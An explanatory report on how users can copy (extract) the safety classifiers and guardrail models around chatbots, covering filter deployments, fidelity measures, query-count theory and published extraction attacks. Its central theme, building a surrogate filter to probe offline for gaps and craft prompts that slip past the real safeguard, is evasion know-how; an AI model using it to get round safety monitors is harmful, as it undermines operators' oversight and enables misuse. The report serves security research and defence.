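# Extraction of safety classifiers and guardrail models by their users

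## What is a safety classifier, and what counts as extracting one?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as allowed or disallowed, often with a numerical score. Companies that run large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) place these classifiers around the main model to catch requests for things like malware or weapons, and answers that would supply them. The guardrail is the part of the system that acts on the label by blocking, replacing or flagging the text. Extraction means that someone who uses the system, or who holds its files, builds a second classifier (the copy, or surrogate) that reproduces the decisions of the original (the target).

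Operators usually train a chatbot to refuse bad requests, then add classifiers to monitor each request because the refusals turn out to be unreliable (Karne, 2026, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for Google DeepMind's monitors in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A copy of a classifier would matter because the classifier is there to catch what the model's training lets through, and a person who can predict its decisions at home can look for its gaps without sending the operator anything.

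### One prompt through a deployed system

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes what happens when a customer's program sends a prompt to a language model on the Azure cloud through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software call another. Classifiers grade the prompt in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) at four levels of severity, from safe to high. If the grade reaches a level that the customer's configuration filters, the call fails with an error code, and the error identifies the category responsible. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and the classifiers grade that too. A filtered answer normally comes back with no content and a field giving the content filter as the reason. If the customer asked for a stream, in which the answer arrives in segments as the model finishes them, the text continues until the filter detects something and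 then stops.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, handles a block differently. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, the customer gets a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a named policy area such as "cyber" or "bio" and a sentence of explanation. The response doesn't include a score. The block can come before any output or partway through. The customer can also ask for a different Claude model to answer declined requests as a fallback. The response names that model, so the customer learns what the classifier decided even when the request ends in a helpful answer.

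Someone using a chat application built on such an API may see much less. When a classifier stops a stream, Anthropic sends no refusal message, so the application's developer decides what the user sees. That could be a plain notice of a block or a sentence that looks just like the model's own polite refusal.

This ambiguity makes the filter harder to copy, because a prompt may be declined either by the classifier or by the model itself. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) note in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that both kinds of refusal carry the same stop reason and are distinguished by the category field. A copier who records every refusal as a block is copying the filter and the model together. If Azure's filtering system is down, Microsoft lets the request complete unfiltered and reports an error in a separate field. A copier who ignored that field would make the opposite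 mistake, recording "allowed" for a prompt that no classifier had read.

Some systems combine the input and output filters in one classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic moved to an "exchange classifier", which first assesses the prompt alone, then reads the answer as the model writes it, in the context of the prompt. A user who wants to extract this classifier must copy a function of both the prompt and the answer, but directly controls only the prompt. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, the same prompt can also be blocked on one run and allowed on the next.

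### Forms of safety classifier

The most accessible form is the moderation API, a service that only classifies. OpenAI offers a free one that returns a yes/no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. Customers can request separate results for a prompt and the generated answer. OpenAI tells them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". In this report's terms, OpenAI supplies a classifier and the customer's code is the guardrail.

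A guardrail model is a language model trained specifically to judge prompts and answers against a safety policy. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the Llama Guard series, ShieldGemma and WildGuard among many others, and describes such models as an external layer that leaves the protected model unaltered. Most of them learned their categories from labelled examples, but Karne also mentions models that reason over a written policy.

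Two other forms of classifier rely on another model for most of their computation. An adapter is a small set of trained weights that turns a frozen base model into a classifier. A probe is a small classifier, sometimes a single linear function, that takes as input the internal activations the protected model already computes while processing the text, so it adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues got error rates comparable to those of prompted LLM classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost, and their findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

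The last type is the refusal behaviour trained into the chatbot itself. It acts as a classifier by sorting prompts into those the model answers and those it declines, but it has no separate file and no published score.

Deployed systems often combine several of these. Anthropic's production system, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, screens all traffic with a linear probe and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the outputs of a probe and a separate classifier. A user sees one decision and cannot readily tell which component produced it.

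### Score, threshold and decision boundary

Most of these forms share a simple structure. The classifier computes a score s(x) for an input x, usually squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and the system compares it with a threshold τ. Following the notation of Kramár and colleagues, the decision is

f(x) = 1 (block) if s(x) > τ, and f(x) = 0 (allow) otherwise.

With the same classifier, the system blocks a prompt that scores 0.62 if the threshold τ is 0.5 and allows it if τ is 0.7. The decision boundary separates inputs that score above τ from those that score below it. Text changes in whole words or characters, so in practice the boundary lies between neighbouring texts, where the system blocks one and allows the other.

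Operators choose τ according to how many false alarms they will tolerate. Karne set every monitor in his comparison to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to a stricter 0.1% on the same source. A cascade needs two thresholds. In the version Kramár and colleagues tested, the system allows anything the probe scores at or below τ₁, blocks anything at or above τ₂, and sends the rest to an LLM. A copy of the probe alone would give the wrong answer for any of these remaining cases where the LLM's verdict differs from the probe's.

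The threshold is a setting that can change. Microsoft lets customers configure its safety policies, so two customers using identical classifiers can face different boundaries. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies relying on its scores may need recalibration. An extracted copy may therefore reproduce a version that the operator has since replaced.

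How much a copier learns per query depends on whether the system reveals the score s(x) or only the label f(x). *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels of access: the label alone, the label with its score, the top few scores, all scores, and the raw values (logits) from which the model computes them. For a classifier with only two labels, the middle three levels coincide, because the probability of one label fixes the probability of the other. That leaves score access, which shows the copier how far an input lies from the boundary, and label-only access, which shows only which side it is on. OpenAI's moderation service gives score access. Anthropic's refusals give the label and, in most cases, a category. Azure is in principle somewhere between, because a customer who can change the severity setting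 and resubmit a prompt can work out which level the prompt falls into, which amounts to a coarse score.

### Two routes to a copy

One way to extract a classifier is to query it and train a copy on its answers. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) formalise this method. The copier submits inputs to a target whose internals are hidden, records the outputs, and trains a surrogate model to match them as closely as possible. A query budget B limits the number of inputs. API customers are well placed to do this because their programs can send prompts in bulk and read structured fields in the replies. Chat users can do the same, but more slowly and with noisier labels.

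The other route is to read the stored weights, the numbers set by training. This route is open to people who own a device, such as a phone, that runs the classifier locally. Zhao and colleagues consider the recovery of a model's parameters most worrying on phones and other local hardware, because the adversary may have physical access. A device owner who gets at the file can also run the classifier as often as the hardware allows, without a query limit.

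Even in the best case, querying a classifier reveals less about its weights than reading them from a device. Jagielski and colleagues point out that nobody can recover a neural network's exact weights from its inputs and outputs alone. In a network built from the common ReLU units, multiplying the weights going into a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out of it by the same number leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Queries can therefore identify at most a family of networks that behave identically, whereas the device owner can read the actual weights. The difference hardly matters for predicting what the filter will block, but it matters to someone who wants to inspect the classifier's internal workings.

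### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Whether an extraction succeeds depends on its goal, and Jagielski and colleagues separate three. In what follows, T(x) is the target's label on input x, C(x) is the copy's label, and y is the correct label, the one the safety policy would give if properly applied. D is a distribution of inputs, meaning a stated mix of prompts.

- Task accuracy: the probability that C(x) = y, for pairs (x, y) drawn from D. The copy does the job well.
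- Fidelity: the probability that C(x) = T(x), for x drawn from D. The copy does what the target does.
- Functional equivalence: C(x) = T(x) for every possible x.

(Jagielski and colleagues define functional equivalence over the model's whole output, scores included. For a filter that only blocks or allows, agreement on labels is the part a user meets.)

Accuracy and fidelity differ wherever the target is wrong. If a filter blocks a harmless question about household bleach, a faithful copy blocks it too, while an accurate copy allows it. Real guardrails make many errors that a faithful copy would reproduce. Karne tested four text guards at the same false-alarm rate. Each caught harmful requests that the protected model would refuse anyway 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as those it would answer.

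Fidelity is also easier to measure than accuracy in this field, because the target's output serves as the reference label, while the "correct" label is open to dispute. When Choi and colleagues built training data for a guardrail model covering finance, medicine and law, they kept a sample only if at least two of three LLMs assigned it the same category of harm, and they discarded 4.8% of the specialist samples they had generated.

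A copier's goal depends on the motive. Jagielski and colleagues call the motive theft when the copier wants the model's economic value without paying to develop it, and reconnaissance when the copy is a means to a later attack on the target. A thief needs only accuracy and would rather correct the target's mistakes than reproduce them. For reconnaissance, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) gives the example of using an extracted model to produce adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. Fidelity matters most here, particularly on altered inputs, because the copier wants to know exactly where the target errs.

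For safety classifiers, reconnaissance seems a more serious concern than theft. Stealing a classifier makes little economic sense when others are freely available. Choi and colleagues, for instance, give away their model, code and data. An operator with an unusually good private classifier might still worry about theft.

Functional equivalence would serve either purpose, since it implies a fidelity of 1 on every distribution, but it is close to impossible to certify. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with access to the weights of both, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Claims about copies trained on query answers are therefore nearly always about fidelity on a particular set of test inputs, and the choice of inputs can make the measured fidelity almost meaningless.

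### The base-rate problem

Suppose the target blocks 20 of 1,000 prompts. A copy that blocks nothing agrees with the target on the other 980, so its fidelity is 98% even though it misses every blocked prompt. A trained copy that blocks 18 of the same 20 prompts, along with 22 that the target allows, has a lower fidelity of 97.6%.

| Copy | Shared blocks (of 20) | Extra blocks (of 980) | Fidelity |
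|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks nothing | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Trained copy | 18 | 22 | 97.6% |
| Blocks everything | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |

By overall fidelity the empty copy wins. The reason is plain from the arithmetic. If the target blocks a share π of the inputs, then

fidelity = π × (agreement on blocked inputs) + (1 − π) × (agreement on allowed inputs),

and when π is small the first term barely counts. A copy that never blocks anything always scores 1 − π.

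In deployed systems π can be far smaller than 2%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, reports added refusals of 0.38% on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 of them. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.05% of production traffic. The empty copy would match that later system on 99.95% of ordinary traffic, and a copier who drew prompts at random from such traffic would submit about 2,000 for each block observed. A serious copier would choose prompts differently, but this would change D and therefore the fidelity figure. The "rule matching rate" above 0.92 that *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports for its copies of commercial guardrails is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of test prompts.

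Reporting agreement separately for the inputs the target blocks and the inputs it allows fixes most of this. The empty copy then shows 0% agreement on blocked inputs and 100% on allowed ones, while the trained copy shows 90% and about 97.8%. Both figures are necessary because a copy that blocks everything would show 100% agreement on blocked inputs. It also helps to know how many of the copy's blocks match the target's. The target allows 22 of the 40 prompts that the trained copy blocks.

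Even separate figures can overstate how closely a copy matches its target if the test inputs are easy. A cake recipe and an undisguised request for a nerve agent are far from the boundary on opposite sides, and any two competent classifiers will agree about both. In the cascade experiments of Kramár and colleagues, a system that relied on the probe's extreme scores and referred only about 8% of inputs to an LLM made fewer errors than either classifier alone, which suggests that a large share of a test set can be this easy. A copy could agree with such a target on all the clear cases and still predict its decisions poorly near the boundary, where classifiers are more likely to differ.

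Jagielski and colleagues measured how much a copy's agreement with its target can drop on inputs unlike ordinary data. They used Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of clothing pictures in ten classes, and gave the copier the most favourable conditions, including the target's own training set. The copy agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of adversarial examples, which they made by altering the test pictures to fool the target, and 60.2% of random noise images. A ten-class image task from 2019 is a poor guide to the size of the drop for a two-class text filter. One should still expect a drop, because training on a target's answers constrains the copy only where there were answers to train on.

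A user doing reconnaissance cares about exactly those inputs. A fidelity figure for a safety classifier therefore needs at least three parts: agreement with the target on inputs it blocks, on inputs it allows, and on inputs whose scores lie within a stated distance of τ. An operator who can see the scores can compute the third part directly, but an outsider who sees only labels has to approximate it, for instance with pairs of similar prompts that the target classifies differently.

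## How many queries does recovering a decision boundary take in theory?

For simple targets, theory gives a fairly exact count of the queries a copier needs. The simplest is a linear classifier. It describes each input by d numbers, called features, multiplies each by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias), and blocks the input if the total is high enough. A linear probe works this way, with a language model's activations as its features. The decision boundary is a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3, and a flat surface called a hyperplane in higher dimensions. To recover it, a copier has to find d weights and one bias.

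### A linear classifier with scores

The total is z(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. With score access, each query gives the copier one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if the equations are independent. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) describes this attack and traces it to Tramèr and colleagues, who used it in 2016 against prediction services that returned confidence values.

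Suppose d = 2, and the classifier returns its total before a sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The scores are 0.5 at (0, 0), 2.5 at (1, 0) and −0.5 at (0, 1). Then

b = 0.5
b + w₁ = 2.5
b + w₂ = −0.5

so the bias is 0.5 and the weights are (2, −1). If the system blocks when z is above 0, the boundary is the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5. Three queries have recovered the whole classifier. Three points on a single line would not have worked, because the third equation would have followed from the other two.

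Services usually return the squeezed score p instead of z, but this hardly helps the operator, since the copier can compute z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Rounding p makes the copy somewhat less precise. To two decimals, the three scores above would be 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and solving from those gives a bias of 0.49 and weights of (1.95, −0.98). Extra queries would reduce the error.

### A linear classifier with labels only

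A copier who sees only labels has no equations to solve, but can find points on the boundary by binary search. The copier takes one blocked input and one allowed input, queries the point halfway between them, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats.

In the example, (1, 0) is blocked and (0, 1) is allowed. A point a fraction t of the way from the first to the second has a total of 2.5 − 3t, so the boundary lies at t = 5/6. A copier who doesn't know this can narrow it down by querying the midpoint of the remaining gap each time. Queries at t = 0.5 (blocked), 0.75 (blocked), 0.875 (allowed) and 0.8125 (blocked) show that the boundary lies between 0.8125 and 0.875. Each query halves the gap, so locating the boundary to within a fraction ε of the starting distance takes log₂(1/ε) queries, or about ten for one part in a thousand.

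Two points determine a line, and d points in general position determine a hyperplane in d dimensions. Searching for d boundary points therefore takes about d log₂(1/ε) queries. No label-only method can do much better, because each answer carries at most one bit and writing down d weights to precision ε takes roughly d log₂(1/ε) bits. The copier learns the weights only up to a positive factor. For example, weights of (4, −2) with a bias of 1 would block exactly the same inputs as the classifier in the example above.

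For d = 4,096, a common width for the activations of a mid-sized language model, and ε near 0.001, the formula gives about 41,000 queries. An attacker with access to the score would need 4,097. Hiding the score therefore increases the number of queries about tenfold, a modest gain for the operator.

The formula's constant factor is less certain. Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote about 2d log(1/ε) for one published algorithm, which could double the figure. But when they tested that algorithm on a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features, it took 900 queries to reach an error of 10⁻⁴, close to the 850 that d log₂(1/ε) gives. Those queries cost 9 cents at the price Amazon then charged per prediction, and 41,000 would cost about $4.

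### When the inputs are texts

The label-only search assumes that the copier can choose any feature vector. With text inputs, the copier can choose only the words, which a model then turns into features, and the point halfway between the feature vectors of two prompts is almost never the feature vector of a third. Chandrasekaran and colleagues raise the same difficulty for other classifiers that first map an input into a feature space. For the method to be sound, a query constructed in that space has to be "realizable", meaning that some actual input produces it.

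This hinders the label-only search much more than it hinders equation solving, which doesn't need specially placed points. If the copier can compute the features, any d + 1 texts with independent feature vectors are enough, and a few thousand varied texts would normally qualify. Computing the features is realistic when the classifier is built on a public base model.

A copier who sees only labels has to learn from texts wherever they fall in feature space. If the texts are drawn at random from some distribution, the standard bound is on the order of d/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is now the share of inputs on which the copy disagrees with the target. For the same values of d and ε, that is about 4 million examples. Neither calculation gives any guarantee for a copier who can't compute the features.

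### Active learning and noisy answers

A copier can do better than random sampling without constructing arbitrary points. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which examples to send to a labeller, usually because labels are expensive. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that an active learner that can make up its own examples is already a model extraction attack, with the target as the labeller and the same number of queries. Any advance in that kind of active learning therefore also reduces the number of queries extraction needs.

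One of their methods suits text better than binary search does. The copier generates a batch of candidate inputs, scores them with the current copy, submits the one nearest the copy's boundary, and retrains on the answer. Against kernel support vector machines, whose boundaries can be curved, they report an improvement of 5 to 224 times over an earlier attack. Their candidates were random points, but the procedure also allows real prompts.

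An operator might try to spoil the search by giving wrong labels at random. Suppose the system flips each label with probability ρ, below one half. The copier can repeat each query and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this raises the number of queries from q to at most

8q ln(q/δ) / (1 − 2ρ)²,

where δ sets the chance of failure. For ρ = 0.4 the factor 8/(1 − 2ρ)² is already 200, but better algorithms need far fewer queries than the bound allows. On the 64-feature classifier, with 40% of labels flipped, extraction took 36,546 queries instead of 900 and cost $3.65. A filter that gives the wrong answer 40% of the time is useless to its operator long before it becomes expensive to copy. (The majority vote does rely on a fresh flip at each repeat. If the system stored its first answer, the copier would have to vary the input slightly instead.)

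Noise that depends on the input is harder to remove. If answers near the boundary are no better than random, a majority vote there can produce the wrong label, and the proof fails. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a scheme that answers each query with a newly drawn classifier from a set of similar, accurate ones. It worked against the best algorithms that construct their own queries, but a simple passive learner still recovered the model. They suspect that an operator who wants to prevent extraction may have to give up some accuracy.

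### Exact recovery of ReLU networks from scores

Most classifiers are not linear. A neural network built from ReLU units is the next simplest case, because it is linear in pieces. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output, the network's score is a linear function of the input. Where a neuron does switch, the slope of the score changes abruptly.

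Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the weights as a secret key and borrowed methods from code-breaking. The attacker queries points along a straight line through the input space and looks for places where the slope of the score changes abruptly. At each of these places a neuron switches on or off, and the size of the change in different directions reveals that neuron's weights.

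Suppose part of the score is 3 × max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1). The neuron switches at (1, 1). Across that point the slope changes by 6 in the x₁ direction and by 3 in the x₂ direction, so the sizes of the two weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. When both inputs increase equally, the slope changes by 3. It would have changed by 9 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs are opposite. The copier now knows the weights are (2, −1) up to a common factor. The copier needs a separate test to find the factor's sign, which determines on which side of the kink the neuron is active. Once the copier knows every neuron in the first layer, it can compute that layer's outputs and attack the second layer the same way.

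With this method, Carlini and colleagues extracted a network that recognizes handwritten digits and has 128 hidden neurons and 100,480 weights. The extraction took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's score differed from the target's by at most about 2⁻²⁵ on any input in the permitted range. A deeper network with 4,020 weights took about 370,000 queries, and both copies are, for practical purposes, functionally equivalent to their targets.

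The conditions favored the copier, who knew the architecture (the number of layers and the neurons in each), could submit any real-valued input, and saw the full output of a network that computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Working out the signs also took time exponential in the size of most networks, which soon becomes infeasible as networks grow. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial method, whose running time grows like a fixed power of the network's size.

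### Exact recovery from labels

Researchers working on these attacks had regarded hiding the score as a defence, but *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) showed that exact recovery is possible without the score. The attack finds points on the boundary by binary search, then uses further searches to measure the boundary's tilt around each point. The tilt depends on which neurons are on, and a suitable set of tilts determines all the weights. The copier can't see which neurons are on at a given point, so they have to try combinations of points until one produces a consistent network.

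That trial and error limits the attack to tiny networks. The largest network tested had about 100,000 weights, but nearly all of them connected 25,120 inputs to four hidden neurons. Extracting it took about 107 million queries, and each attack in the experiments finished within several hours on one processor core. According to the paper's analysis, the number of queries doubles with every added neuron, and the computing time grows even faster.

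*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to guess. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, which form where a neuron switches on or off. A copier can find these switching points without seeing any scores by following a flat piece until it bends. Creases that belong to the same neuron together reveal its weights up to a factor. To find the sign of that factor, the copier moves away from a crease in both directions and notes which way the next bend comes sooner. That tends to be the side where the neuron is on, because an active neuron affects the layers after it. The comparison is unreliable at any one crease, so the copier takes a majority vote over hundreds of them.

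The target was an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 weights. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours. The experiment was a proof of concept that relied partly on access to the network's internals. The implementation calculated the boundary's tilt from the weights instead of measuring it with queries, and assumed that all earlier layers had already been recovered perfectly. The 16 hours also exclude sorting the creases by neuron, which would have taken weeks if done naively. The experiment supports the mathematics of each step, but it doesn't establish what resources an outsider would need for the whole attack.

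### Is the label-only attack really polynomial?

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, object that the attack requires the copier to find inputs where each neuron switches on or off, and some neurons rarely switch. A neuron that is always off doesn't hinder the attack because it contributes nothing to the output. But one that is always on (a "persistent" neuron) affects every later layer, so if the copier can't recover its weights, the error carries forward and can stop the attack.

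In 20-layer networks trained on two standard image sets and given random inputs, the chance that the most extreme neurons in each layer were in their rarer state fell exponentially with depth. The search found a neuron's creases at a rate roughly proportional to how often the neuron switched. Deep networks can therefore require exponentially many queries, even if a polynomial number is enough when every neuron switches reasonably often.

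Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their attack could fail in some cases, but thought such cases unlikely in normally trained networks. Their target had four hidden layers, so both sets of results can be right. The objection matters more for recovering a network exactly than for predicting its labels. If a neuron stays on for nearly every input, it behaves like a linear function, and a copy that treats it as one will almost always give the same label. Ito and colleagues use this in their remedy, "cross-layer extraction", which recovers the combined effect of such neurons from creases in the following layer. The copy is not equivalent to the target on every possible input, but its fidelity can be extremely high.

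A second paper, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), replaces the walk along the boundary with a calculation on creases the copier has already collected. In a test with 50 creases per neuron, the calculation found the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons, while the older method found it for 337. The paper also reports what it describes as the first complete label-only attack on trained deep ReLU networks without access to their internals. The copies agreed with their targets on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

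Those networks had only 16 neurons per layer and four or six hidden layers, so at most 96 hidden neurons. Even so, the attack used 400,000 creases for each six-layer network. The 2025 paper describes measuring the tilt on both sides of a crease with a separate search along every input coordinate. If the newer attack works the same way on images of 784 pixels, it needs more than 600 million binary searches, each taking several queries.

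| Attack | Access | Hidden neurons | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Scores | 128 | About 3 million queries, under an hour |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 4 | About 107 million queries, within several hours |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels, with some steps using internals | 832 | About 24.5 hours on 256 cores, sorting excluded |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 96 | 400,000 creases |

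Another standard assumption, that the copier already knows the network's architecture, has weakened. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover the number and width of the layers together with the weights. The copier guesses a layer's width and runs part of the attack. If the guess is too large, the weights recovered for the next layer end in a run of zeros, one for each extra neuron. A guess of 20 for a layer of 16 leaves four zeros. The method needs raw scores, but it means that keeping the architecture secret offers less protection than it seemed to.

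### Why these attacks do not carry over to a transformer guardrail

All of these attacks are on fully connected ReLU networks. Guardrail models are usually transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and four differences make the attacks hard to apply to them.

These attacks depend on moving an input by tiny amounts, which the copier can't do with text. Chen and colleagues located boundary points to a precision of between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list and looks up a vector for each one, so changing even one token moves the input a large distance. The copier can submit an enormous number of different texts, but can't move an input gradually along a line or follow a flat piece of the boundary to its edge.

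Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, also removes the piecewise-linear structure. It multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and weights them with an exponential function, so the score curves smoothly instead of having the flat pieces and sharp kinks of a ReLU network. Many language models also use smooth functions in place of ReLU. Carlini and colleagues said the only fundamental assumption of their 2020 attack was that the network uses ReLU, and that an activation function that isn't piecewise linear would prevent the attack.

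The number of queries also grows with the size of the network. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per weight on its largest network. At that rate, a guardrail model with a billion weights would take 30 billion queries. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the attacker can see scores and that deeper networks don't need more queries per weight. The complete label-only attack of 2026 handled networks of roughly 14,000 weights.

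Numerical precision is the remaining obstacle. The attacks assume 64-bit arithmetic or something close to it, but operators commonly run language models in 16-bit formats or smaller. In one of these, bfloat16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so rounding would erase the tiny changes the copier needs to measure. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, the results are sensitive to precision. When Chen and colleagues tightened their boundary search from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ on one four-neuron network, the bound on the copy's error fell from about 0.07 to less than 0.0001.

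Larger budgets and better algorithms could reduce the problems of size and precision. Discrete inputs and attention are more fundamental problems, because they remove the geometry that the attacks exploit. All four are obstacles to exact recovery. An attacker can instead train a copy on the target's answers to ordinary texts, which requires neither tiny input changes nor 64-bit scores.

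## How well do copies trained on query answers match their targets in experiments?

Someone can train a copy on a target model's answers without knowing how the target works inside. In the experiments discussed here, the better copies of image classifiers agree with their targets on about 88% to 98% of ordinary pictures. Copies of language models that grade other models' answers give exactly the same grade as their targets about half the time at best, although they agree much more often about which of two answers is better. There is less evidence on copies of safety classifiers.

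### The query-and-train loop

The procedure is simple enough to list.

1. Gather candidate inputs. For a safety classifier these would be prompts, or prompts with answers, some harmless and some not.
2. Submit a batch to the target and record each label, with the score if the target returns one.
3. Train the copy on the recorded pairs, usually starting from a pretrained language model.
4. Find inputs on which the copy and the target disagree, or on which the copy is unsure.
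5. Choose or write more inputs of that kind and return to step 2, until the query budget runs out.

A copier can stop after step 3. Steps 4 and 5 make the attack adaptive.

The training in step 3 is the same as for any classifier, except that the target supplies the answers. If the target reports a score p for an input and the copy's current score is q, the usual loss is

L = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)],

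which is smallest when q = p. For a prompt that the target scores at 0.62, a copier with score access pulls the copy towards 0.62. A copier who sees only that the system blocked the prompt has to set p = 1, which pulls the copy towards 1, exactly as for a prompt with a score of 0.99. Researchers call this kind of training distillation, especially when someone does it openly to get a smaller model.

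Step 4 is difficult because the copier has to query the target to find out whether it disagrees with the copy. To find likely disagreements, the copier can submit the inputs nearest the copy's decision boundary, as in the active learning described earlier, or write variations of prompts on which the two have already disagreed. If the target blocks a question about medicine doses and the copy allows it, a few rewordings will help show whether the target blocked it because of the drug, the quantity or the stated purpose.

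The copier also has to set aside a random sample of inputs to measure how often the copy agrees with the target. Adaptively chosen inputs are chosen to be hard, so agreement on them would usually understate agreement on ordinary text.

### Natural, synthetic and adaptively chosen inputs

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues recovered linear classifiers by solving equations and also trained copies of neural networks on query answers. In 2019, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published Knockoff Nets, a method that queries an image classifier with pictures from existing collections and trains a copy on the probabilities it returns. Jagielski and colleagues class the method's goal as task accuracy, so its success shows that a copier can get a useful classifier this way but is little evidence of fidelity.

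Krishna and colleagues extended the approach to text in the same year. Their targets were built on BERT, an early pretrained language model, and Zhao and colleagues report that query access alone was enough to make copies that performed competitively. Later, He and colleagues found that such copies were vulnerable to adversarial examples in much the same way as their targets. This matters more than the copy's accuracy to someone doing reconnaissance, because inputs that fool the copy may well fool the target too.

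These attacks differ mainly in where the inputs come from. Natural inputs are existing texts or pictures, which are easy to obtain and realistic. Synthetic inputs are made up by the copier, often with another model. Wang and Luan distinguish attacks that use existing data from attacks that start without any and refine synthetic queries using the target's outputs. In practice, natural and synthetic inputs are easy to combine. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on language models, includes an attack that starts with three seed queries and adds 498 queries from templates and 499 follow-ups to the target's answers, using its full budget of 1,000 queries.

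The attack on commercial chatbots in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* did better with adaptive inputs than with sampled or purely synthetic ones in most comparisons. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adaptive choice more cleanly in *JUDGESTEALER*, where they copied language models that grade answers. They reran their attack with randomly chosen inputs and left the rest of the method unchanged. With 600 queries, adaptive choice raised the copy's agreement with the target about which of two answers is better from 74.0% to 78.3% on one set of questions and from 75.8% to 77.1% on another. Agreement on exact grades rose by about one point on both.

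These gains are small, but they would probably be larger for a safety classifier, because blocks are so rare in ordinary traffic that a copier needs synthetic or selected prompts to see both labels. The judge experiment suggests that once the copier has plenty of examples of each label, choosing prompts more carefully adds only a few points.

### How much of the agreement comes from the queries?

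Two classifiers built for the same task agree on most inputs even if they were developed independently. An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows how large this agreement can be. The target had 193 million weights and was trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The copier could query the target for labels on the 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes.

Jagielski and colleagues trained one model on the target's answers and an otherwise identical one on ImageNet's public labels, which required no queries. On a lenient measure that considers the five most likely classes, the first model agreed with the target on 96.2% of test pictures and the second on 95.1%. Using 1.3 million queries therefore raised agreement by about one percentage point. When the models were trained on a tenth of the pictures, agreement was 86.4% and 85.0%.

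The same is likely true of guardrails, at least in part. A model trained on public datasets of prompts labeled harmful or harmless would agree with most commercial filters about most prompts. A copy's fidelity therefore needs to be compared with that of a model trained without querying the target. The classifier that blocks nothing, from the base-rate example, is a weaker comparison because it only shows how much agreement results from blocks being rare.

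Queries matter a lot when public labels are missing, and the copier can get more out of them by also training on unlabelled data. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They compared copies trained only on pictures that the target had labelled with copies trained using MixMatch, which also trains on the copy's own guesses for the remaining pictures.

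| Pictures | Training method | Fidelity, 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Labelled pictures only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| SVHN | Labelled pictures only | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 96.4% | 97.5% | 97.6% |

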